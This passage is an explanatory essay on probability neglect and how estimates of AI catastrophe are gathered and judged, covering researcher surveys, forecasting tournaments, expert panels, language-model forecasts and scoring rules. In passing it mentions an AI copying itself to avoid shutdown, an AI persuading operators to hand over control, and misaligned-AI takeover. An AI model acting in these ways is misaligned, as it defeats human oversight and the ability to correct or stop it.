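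The public receives doom estimates as numbers, so people are likely to overweight them if they respond as the students who read the odds did. But people also have their own experience of AI. A year of daily chatbot use without harm may feel like evidence of safety, even though it shows almost nothing about the danger from a far more capable system. When experimenters gave people both a description and repeated experience, the description mattered most at the beginning, and people drifted towards underweighting as the rounds went on.

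### Comparisons that help

*Making Low Probabilities Useful*, by Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), reports the study in which people offered the same average premium against three very different risks. The researchers described chemical plants with different chances of a serious accident and tested whether people could judge how safe the plants were. They also compared the plants with other dangers, such as fatal car accidents.

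Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people need fairly rich context before they can judge differences between low probabilities. They need comparison cases at several points on the probability scale, drawn from situations that evoke their own sense of risk. One comparison might not be enough. If a resident learns only that a plant is safer than driving, she can't tell whether its risk is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000,000, since either would be safer than driving. If she can also picture a dangerous drive and a very safe one, and knows the odds for each, she can place the plant between them.

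They explain the result with Hsee's idea of evaluability, which holds that a number affects people's judgments only if they can tell whether it is good or bad. If so, people are insensitive to small probabilities partly because of how they receive them, and better presentation could help. It is less clear whether this would work for extinction. Many familiar events have a 10% probability, but none of them would kill everyone, so the feelings they evoke may be much too mild.

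### A catastrophe without precedent

Nobody can learn from human extinction the way communities can learn from floods. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, built a theory on this difference in *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016). In the familiar "tragedy of the commons", many people use a shared resource, such as a pasture, and each gains by taking too much. Societies can overcome this because they see the damage and learn to agree on limits. Wiener argued that they have no chance to learn this way from rare global catastrophes.

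Wiener named three causes of neglect. The first is the "unavailability heuristic", where people underrate a danger because no example comes to mind. The second is "mass numbing", where concern fails to grow with the number of victims. The third is "underdeterrence", where the threat of punishment or lawsuits does little to restrain people whose mistake could destroy the courts along with everyone else. The public often worries more than experts do about familiar dangers, but Wiener expected it to worry less than experts about catastrophes that have never happened.

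Wiener also argued for acting early because an extinction leaves no second chance. Uncertainty alone is a weaker reason, because a government that is unsure about a new pesticide can allow it, watch for harm and withdraw it. He didn't conclude that every precaution is worthwhile, since a precaution against one catastrophe can raise the risk of another.

Surveys suggest that most people do not round the risk of extinction down to zero. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people in the United States and China how likely humanity was to go extinct, from any cause, within about a century. The median answer was 5% among Americans and 15% among Chinese respondents, and about three-quarters of people in each country said 1% or more. These were online samples of a few hundred people or fewer, but the American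 median is close to the 6% median that Coleman and colleagues cite from a survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk. These probabilities do not show the gap that Wiener expected between experts and the public.

The tendency to treat a small risk as no risk shows up more clearly in how people set priorities. When Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should be society's very highest priority, the median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. In one American sample that considered the risk alone, 63% agreed that reducing it should be the very highest priority. When another sample ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

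These rankings don't prove that people are neglecting probability. How much a society should spend on a danger depends on how far the spending would reduce it, and someone could believe in a 5% risk but doubt that anyone knows how to lower it. Nearly all respondents in one sample thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask by how much. People may also feel a stronger duty to those suffering now.

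Coleman and his co-authors tested whether the 30% threshold affects people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first said how likely a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This made the much greater scale of extinction more obvious, and the median threshold for extinction fell from 20% to 9.5%. But this group did not prioritize preventing extinction over issues such as healthcare and education significantly more than the control group did.

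Coleman and colleagues think people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but this experiment is weak evidence for that. The exercise cut from 75% to 63% the share of people whose threshold was above their own estimate of the risk. If each person in that 12% had moved a full point towards extinction on the seven-point priority scale, the average would have risen by about 0.12. The observed difference was 0.10, and a study of this size can't reliably distinguish either figure from zero. In a separate experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected-value reasoning also left priorities unchanged, though it lowered the median estimate of extinction risk from 12% to 5%.

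### How bad extinction seems

People might also set a high threshold because they don't think extinction is much worse than a disaster that kills most people. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, using a test adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

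If only the immediate deaths matter, going from 0% to 80% is worse than going from 80% to 100%, because the first step kills 6.4 billion of today's eight billion people and the second kills 1.6 billion. But Parfit thought the second step was worse, because survivors could rebuild, while extinction would end the human future. The table shows how many people agreed with him under different versions of the question.

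| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
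| Humanity reaches a very long and happy future unless it goes extinct | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and overlook the long-term consequences. The zebra and sterility versions, which they designed to make the immediate harm less gripping, raised agreement with Parfit, although the sterility result fell just short of significance in the American sample. The reminder also raised agreement, but half of the British respondents and most of the Americans still disagreed with him after reading it, so some of them may care more about people who are alive now.

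This experiment involves no probabilities, so the people who disagreed with Parfit were not showing probability neglect. But if Parfit is right, someone can believe a 5% doom estimate, give it full weight, and still respond too weakly because they underrate the harm.

### From dismissal to alarm

Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios*, published in The New Republic after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, discusses people who ignore dangers. Some believe that they personally will be fine. Others remember false alarms, or dismiss a disaster because they hate thinking about it. Complacency can then spread through a group. As a remedy, Sunstein suggested reminding people of cases where things went wrong and directing their attention to the worst outcome.

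Recent disasters seem to affect people's decisions, as when they rush to buy insurance after an earthquake. That can be reasonable for someone who didn't know the local odds, since the earthquake is evidence of the risk. Hertwig's button experiment is a cleaner test because the odds never changed, so students could learn no more from later clicks than from earlier ones. Even so, the outcomes in the second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. However, the students chose when to stop, and some may have stopped because the latest outcomes had convinced them.

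The evidence on vividness is weaker. The gruesome description of cancer in Sunstein's arsenic experiment raised average payments, but not significantly. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* found that when the odds were vague, worry predicted what people would pay much better than their own probability estimates did. That is a correlation, and it doesn't show why some people worried and others didn't.

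A person with a threshold of concern at, say, 1% would ignore every risk below it and dread every risk above it, so a small rise in her estimate could change her response completely. But the insurance bids would look the same if some people were habitually anxious and others habitually calm. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to follow the same people as the danger became more likely or more vivid, and see whether they jumped from paying nothing to paying far too much.

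Even if Sunstein's remedy works, it may only replace one kind of probability neglect with the other. People who ignored a 1% risk until a frightening scenario made them dread it may still not be responding to its probability.

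## How estimates of AI catastrophe are obtained

In the experiments on shocks, side effects and arsenic, the experimenters chose the probabilities and told people what they were. A doom estimate, by contrast, is a number somebody gave, usually when asked. Researchers have asked AI scientists in surveys, forecasters in a tournament with cash bonuses, and lately AI models, while journalists have asked company heads. The answers range from well below 1% to far above 10%, partly because the questions differed.

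### Surveys of AI researchers

Many of the survey figures in circulation come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey. The group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The group paid participants, and 2,778 people took part, 15% of those it contacted.

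AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of a question about extinction, which they answered with a probability. Nearly all respondents also divided 100% probability among possible long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
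| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcomes | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The third question covers only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome in the first, so its probability can't be higher, yet its median and mean estimates were. Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 3.2 points between groups this large, and the gap also appeared in 2022. Naming a cause may make the disaster easier to imagine.

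On the first question, the mean is about three times the median because most people gave low numbers and a minority gave very high ones. Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 40% and 80%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 15.9%, close to the real figures. The two highest answers account for 120 of the 159 percentage points in the total. If both were 20%, the mean would fall to 7.9% and the median would still be 5%.

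A journalist can accurately report either 5% (the median) or 16% (the mean) from the same answers. The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent thinks. But someone who considers every respondent equally likely to be right, and wants one probability for calculating an expected loss, should use the mean.

Claims that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction come from the same data. The share giving 10% or more ranged from 38% to 51% across the four questions, and exceeded half only on the question about losing control. In 2022, when that question also had a median of 10%, only 162 people answered it. These claims also tend to omit the survey's wording about disempowerment. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the survey's leader writes that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence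 the share is low. If a writer also omits the 10% figure, half of researchers appear to expect extinction.

Researchers who are worried about AI might be more willing to fill in such a survey. AI Impacts answers this objection well, at least for the median. Respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, and 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. The mean is more exposed to this bias because a few very high answers can move it.

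According to the American commentator Richard Hanania, a quarter of the researchers in a December 2024 survey put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more, with a median of 10%. The survey appears to be the fourth AI Impacts round. The median answer to the question about losing control had already been 10% twice, so the new median alone is not a sign of growing alarm.

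### The 2022 tournament

The AI Impacts survey takes a researcher about 15 minutes to complete. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and asked participants to argue with one another about the answers. It recruited 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biology and other sources of danger, and 89 superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-run, mostly geopolitical questions.

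The participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, explaining their reasons to one another in writing and revising their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers combined the teams so that each contained both experts and superforecasters. In the final stage, each team read a summary of another team's reasoning and could revise again.

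The organisers could not pay anyone for being right about the year 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that they instead tried bonuses for participants who wrote persuasive explanations and also predicted other participants' forecasts accurately. For example, a superforecaster who put the risk at 0.1% would predict well if she expected the experts to say 4% and their median came out near that. This gives her a reason to understand people she disagrees with, but a group could predict one another perfectly and all be wrong about AI. The participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction from every cause.

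The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% and 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds after months of discussion with money offered for persuading others.

Some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details in the meantime, and another doubted that written comment threads could handle such complicated subjects. The experts also weren't a random sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many in that movement were already worried about AI. By one reader's account, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts'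 medians may partly reflect who was willing to stay.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a second attempt, in April and May 2023, with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Participants had eight weeks, background reading and video calls, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

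The two groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Severe harm included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction.

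Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Answering it should close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) then collected 75 more such questions by interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters.

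### How the forecasters have done so far

Superforecasters are so called because they were accurate on questions that resolve within about two years, but their recent record on AI is poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared earlier predictions with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated that progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

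This is limited evidence against the superforecasters' 0.38%. Todd checked predictions about what AI can do, and someone who misjudges how fast AI improves may still be right about how dangerous it is. In the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI also agreed to a surprising extent on 45 short-run indicators. If both groups expected much the same things by 2030, we can't learn much from what happens by then about which group is right about 2100.

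Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gives a different reason for collecting forecasts that nobody can score yet. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he compares them to surveys of professional forecasters about inflation and unemployment, which have run since the 1960s and let economists track how expectations change.

### A standing panel

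The institute has since set up something similar for AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a group of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who answer new questions every month. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel considered the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed over a tenth of the world's population (more than 800 million people today) within five years.

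The experts also gave estimates for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table shows the experts' median estimates. The middle column comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), and the other medians come from its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

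| By the end of | Slow AI progress | No assumption about progress | Rapid AI progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes a catastrophe five times as likely by 2050 or 2100, and about twelve times as likely by 2030. The 5% for 2100 is not directly comparable with the 3% that experts gave in the tournament, because the 3% was for extinction. For a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100, the panel's experts gave 10%, half of what the tournament's experts had given four years earlier. The two groups were made up of different people, so it is hard to say whether anyone became less worried.

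Estimates for smaller disasters are much higher. The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. The superforecasters' low estimates for extinction therefore do not come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

Some studies use "catastrophe" for outcomes much closer to this lower level. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts judged that 18 of those risks had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes. In this survey, a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms would each count as catastrophic. The panel's threshold is about 800 times as many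 deaths, and financial damage alone can't meet it.

An estimate's meaning can also change when it is reported, as happened with an early result from the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts what percentage of panel members would say, in 2030, that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will call progress rapid, whatever happens, should answer 23% even if she thinks rapid progress is nearly impossible. The institute corrected its wording after readers pointed this out, according to a note on its *Introducing LEAP*.

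### Individual statements

A person who gives a figure in an interview or a post is usually not answering a fixed question. In the *Financial Times* in September 2026, the economist Tim Harford cited Hubinger's "more than 10%" alongside a recent BBC interview with Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such numbers are not based on any sound method.

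When a statement doesn't answer a fixed question, other people can make it more specific as they repeat it. Amodei spoke of a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose staff write forecasting questions, described this as an estimate of human extinction within the next few decades and linked to an Axios report of his remark.

Some forecasters publish the steps behind their estimates, so readers who disagree can see which number they dispute. Samotsvety (2024), a team of forecasters with a strong record, published its members' notes on disasters that might come before an existential catastrophe. One member gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years. The same member gave a 70% chance of a million deaths due to AI, including deaths in AI-powered wars, if superintelligence arrived in that time, and a 20% chance if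 it did not. Together these imply an overall chance of 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40%.

In another note from the same exercise, a forecaster wrote "I oscillate a bunch between 0.2% and 20%" and wondered about combining several of his own answers with a geometric average. The geometric average of those two numbers is 2%, while the ordinary average is 10.1%, so the choice of average alone changes his estimate about fivefold.

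Skilled forecasters also disagree with one another. According to a comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 13 Samotsvety forecasters had put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe prevented it. A takeover need not kill everyone, but this is still far higher than the 0.38% chance of extinction from AI estimated by the tournament's superforecasters.

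### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest known effect on these estimates is unrelated to expertise. The institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside the tournament. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from all causes and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in the blank in "a 1-in-X chance". It first showed them ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). The median estimate was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

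The first estimate fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The AI estimate fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss from extinction is 160 million lives at 2% and about 270 at 1 in 30 million. A government that relied on the public's 2% estimate would treat AI as an emergency, while one that relied on the lower estimate might reasonably give priority to common accidents, such as falls from ladders.

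The cause of the drop is unclear because the Forecasting Research Institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time. The examples may have acted as anchors, which are numbers that pull people's answers towards them. Someone who has just read about lightning and presidents may feel that 1 in 1,000 is far too high for the end of humanity. Percentages may push answers up, because people mostly see them in elections and weather forecasts and so tend to think of whole numbers between 1 and 99. One reader of the institute's announcement proposed separating the two causes by asking for percentages after showing the rare examples, and for "1 in X" after showing common ones, such as a 1-in-6 roll of a die.

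Another reader suggested that many people have only a vague belief that extinction is possible but very unlikely, and that they write down whatever looks small in the format they are given, which could be 2% or 1 in 30 million. If this is right, neither median measures a probability that people had in mind beforehand.

An employee of the institute, giving a personal view, said the size of the effect of question format had surprised the institute. The employee thought the format had probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, since most of the experts already had considered opinions and superforecasters are more comfortable with probabilities. A critic replied that even if experts were a thousand times less sensitive than the public, a change of format could still shift their estimates several hundredfold.

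AI Impacts has defended its own respondents on similar grounds. A researcher who believes the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number should write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if all of them meant a tiny probability. Both points are persuasive. AI Impacts also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and so should have come across other examples of rare events, give similar or somewhat higher numbers. This point is weaker, because people who find the danger plausible are also more likely to spend time thinking about it.

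AI Impacts' medians also stayed between 5% and 10% across four questions, but all four asked for percentages, so we can't infer from their agreement how asking for "1 in X" would have changed the answers. On other subjects, small changes in wording changed the same researchers' forecasts a great deal. Grace and colleagues found that they expected an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance of machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. In another comparison, some researchers gave the year by which the "every task" milestone would have a given probability, and others gave its probability by a given year. The even-odds date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. These effects are large for experts, although a factor of two is far smaller than a factor of 600,000.

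### AI models as forecasters

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) the first AI Impacts question, word for word. He ran every model five times at each setting it offered and asked for a probability between 0 and 1, a range, the most likely cause and a short explanation.

The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the 1,321 human researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The typical estimate rose with the price of the model, from 7.0% for the cheapest to 13.2% for the most expensive, which are usually more capable. Newer models agreed more closely with one another but did not give higher estimates, and extra reasoning before answering hardly changed the estimates. In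 88% of answers, the most likely cause was loss of control over AI.

The 241 estimates are not independent. Developers train their models on much of the same text, which may well include the AI Impacts results, and 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the answers are probably an average of what humans have written, shaped by companies' later training of the models. Someone who asks a chatbot for its doom estimate may get a figure near 10% and take it for a settled view, although the researchers behind such figures disagree widely. Kauk used only one English prompt, so it is also unknown whether the models would give estimates as low as one in several million if asked for "1 in X" after a list of rare events.

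The Forecasting Research Institute has a more elaborate version, the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), launched in September 2026, which takes forecasts from four of the most capable models. Every week, each model searches the web, reads what it finds, and submits its probabilities with a brief rationale. The published figure is the median of the four forecasts.

On 10 September 2026, the median forecast from four AI models put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are more than double the expert panel's. Forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so a different choice of four models could easily have moved the median. The institute also collects forecasts that assume faster progress. The forecasts for 2030 were about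 1.4 times as high on the assumption that AI capabilities in March 2027 would be at the high end of each model's predictions.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in July 2026 a model matched the superforecasters on the institute's benchmark of forecasting questions. That is a better track record than most people who give doom estimates have, but it comes from questions that have already resolved. The models can also search the web and build on the human estimates they find, so their forecasts may not be independent evidence.

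The project also forecasts much smaller disasters, such as AI-related incidents that kill 100,000 people or do $220 billion in damage, and Harford mentions thresholds as low as a thousand lives or a billion pounds. He sees this as an advantage because people can check the forecasts against losses of that size. For example, if the models put the chance of each of 50 unrelated disasters at 10%, about five should happen, and if 15 did, the forecasts would look too low. Testing the real forecasts will take longer, because many of them cover the same kind of incident at different sizes and dates, and one bad cyberattack could settle several of them at once. Even accurate forecasts of billion-pound losses would be evidence for the extinction forecasts only if the two kinds of disaster have similar causes, and several of the sceptics and worriers in the 2023 study would dispute that they do.

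## Whether the estimates can be trusted

After months of argument in the 2022 tournament, the median expert's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was still about eight times the median superforecaster's. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should not rely on either estimate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they call such forecasts highly misleading. They republished the essay in October 2026 because, they wrote in a new preface, talk of p(doom) was driving public debate and policy attention to an unprecedented degree.

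Narayanan and Kapoor think that a government should explain any probability it acts on, because in a liberal democracy it should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it forbids companies to release AI models openly because the chance of extinction is 10%, it should be able to tell them where the 10% came from. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a theory, or a record of good judgment, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for extinction from AI.

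### Past cases and theories

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt estimated from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, another critique of doom estimates, begins with Graunt because anyone could repeat his calculation and check the estimate against the next year's records.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class takes some judgment, since the insurer could use drivers in the same city or of the same age. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and suggest that the choice might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these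 whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

Even an estimate presented as a personal belief depends on how the event is classified. Cosmos Institute cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that anyone who gives a probability for a single event must first decide what kind of event it is. Someone who classes AI with other new technologies will start from a low number, while someone who classes it as an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence may start from a much higher one.

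A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but scientists can estimate how often large impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for AI. Some researchers have used guesses about the number of computations in a human brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI will need, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control that AI.

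Another difference, which a commenter on their essay pointed out, is that the risk from AI "without precautions" is hard to define. For asteroids, the risk if people do nothing is a clear baseline for judging a plan to deflect them. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable partly because customers want products that follow instructions.

Extrapolation can also fail when there is plenty of data. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, takes the trend in a record of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and extends it until the death toll reaches the whole human race. This gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from terrorism within 50 years, an estimate titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The trend holds over three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation assumes it holds for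 another seven. If the trend curves down slightly, the true probability could be a thousand times lower.

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgment. In one survey that titotal describes, AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons tournament participants gave for their numbers. Participants suggested that an AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, or look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch more credible than anyone else's.

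### How forecasters are scored

People can trust a forecaster who can't fully explain her numbers if her earlier forecasts were accurate. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are two common measures of that accuracy.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.16. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and scores nearer zero are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 70% scores −0.36 and a forecast of 60% scores −0.51. Under both rules, a forecaster gets the best score on average by reporting the probability she believes.

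Neither the Brier score nor the logarithmic score penalises exaggerating a remote risk much. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance, a forecaster says 1%, and the event doesn't happen. Her Brier score is 0.0001 and her logarithmic score is −0.01, both almost perfect. She has overstated the risk ten-thousandfold, but the penalty is far smaller than for saying 60% instead of 70% on an ordinary question. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster who puts extinction at 1% may have a better overall record than one who puts it at one in a million, and still be the worse judge of extinction.

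Narayanan and Kapoor call the overestimation of very small probabilities "simply empirically undetectable", and illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G. The true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. F is better by construction, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and on the order of a trillion with the Brier score.

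Those counts depend on F and G forecasting different events, so that each has her own luck. If they forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out.

With the logarithmic score, F and G differ only when the true probability p is below 0.01. On such a question, F's expected advantage is

p ln(p / 0.01) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / 0.99).

This averages about 0.0025 as p runs from 0 to 0.01. Only one question in a hundred is of this kind, so F's average advantage over all questions, d, is about 0.000025.

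When the questions are different, the variance of each forecaster's score is 0.25 per question, and the difference between their averages over N questions each has a variance of 0.5/N. F has a 95% chance of finishing ahead if d is 1.645 times the standard deviation of that difference, so

N = 1.645² × 0.5 / d² ≈ 2 billion.

This is about twenty times Narayanan and Kapoor's figure, because they left out the constants and gave only an order of magnitude.

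When F and G answer the same questions, they get identical scores on 99 out of 100, whatever the outcomes. The variance of the difference between their scores falls from 0.5 per question to about 0.000025, and N falls to about 110,000. If every question has a true probability below 1%, so that their scores differ on all of them, N is about 1,100. The same steps give the counts for the Brier score.

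| Score | Narayanan and Kapoor's count | Different questions | Same questions | Same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithmic | 100 million | 2 billion | 110,000 | 1,100 |
| Brier | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 80,000 | 800 |

The counts in the last two columns should be roughly a quarter higher. They assume that the scores follow a bell curve, which is only a rough fit when five or six of the 1,100 events would happen.

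G's habit is therefore detectable, at least in principle. Answering more than a thousand questions about rare events would be a lot of work for a person, but not for an AI model. Gross exaggeration can be caught with fewer questions. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events that are really one in a million, she should expect about three to happen. Almost certainly none will, and the chance of that would be only 5% if her estimates were right.

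Very small probabilities still cannot be tested. To detect someone who never gives a probability below one in a million, F would need more than ten million shared questions about events even rarer than that. No record of forecasts could show whether the public's estimate of 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI was better than 1 in 3 million.

A forecaster who did well on a thousand rare events might still be bad at forecasting extinction. Many of the questions would be about events such as earthquakes and bank failures, and she could do well by looking up how often they happen. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her record on elections is no reason to believe her. Similarly, a forecaster who exaggerates only the dangers of AI would pass a test about earthquakes. This objection does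 not depend on how many forecasts it takes to separate F from G, and it is much harder to answer than the one about scoring.

### Reasons to expect bias

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and someone who believes that can reasonably fear that the change will be terrible. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to the overlap between forecasters and effective altruists. Like Isaac King, they say that people use a high p(doom) to signal group membership.

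In other fields, outcomes expose forecasters' biases. If election forecasters always favoured incumbents, people would notice after a few elections. A bias shared by AI forecasters could last indefinitely, and a new tournament might even hide it. Organisers who reward participants for predicting one another's answers give them a reason to start from the last tournament's medians, which are now public. The estimates could then converge even if nobody had learned anything new about AI.

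titotal describes a mistake that can affect anyone who tries to be modest. Asked for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption within 50 years, an imaginary man called Ed replies that he knows little about volcanoes, that 99% confidence in its not happening would be arrogant, and that he will therefore say 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his modesty has led him to overstate the risk about 700-fold.

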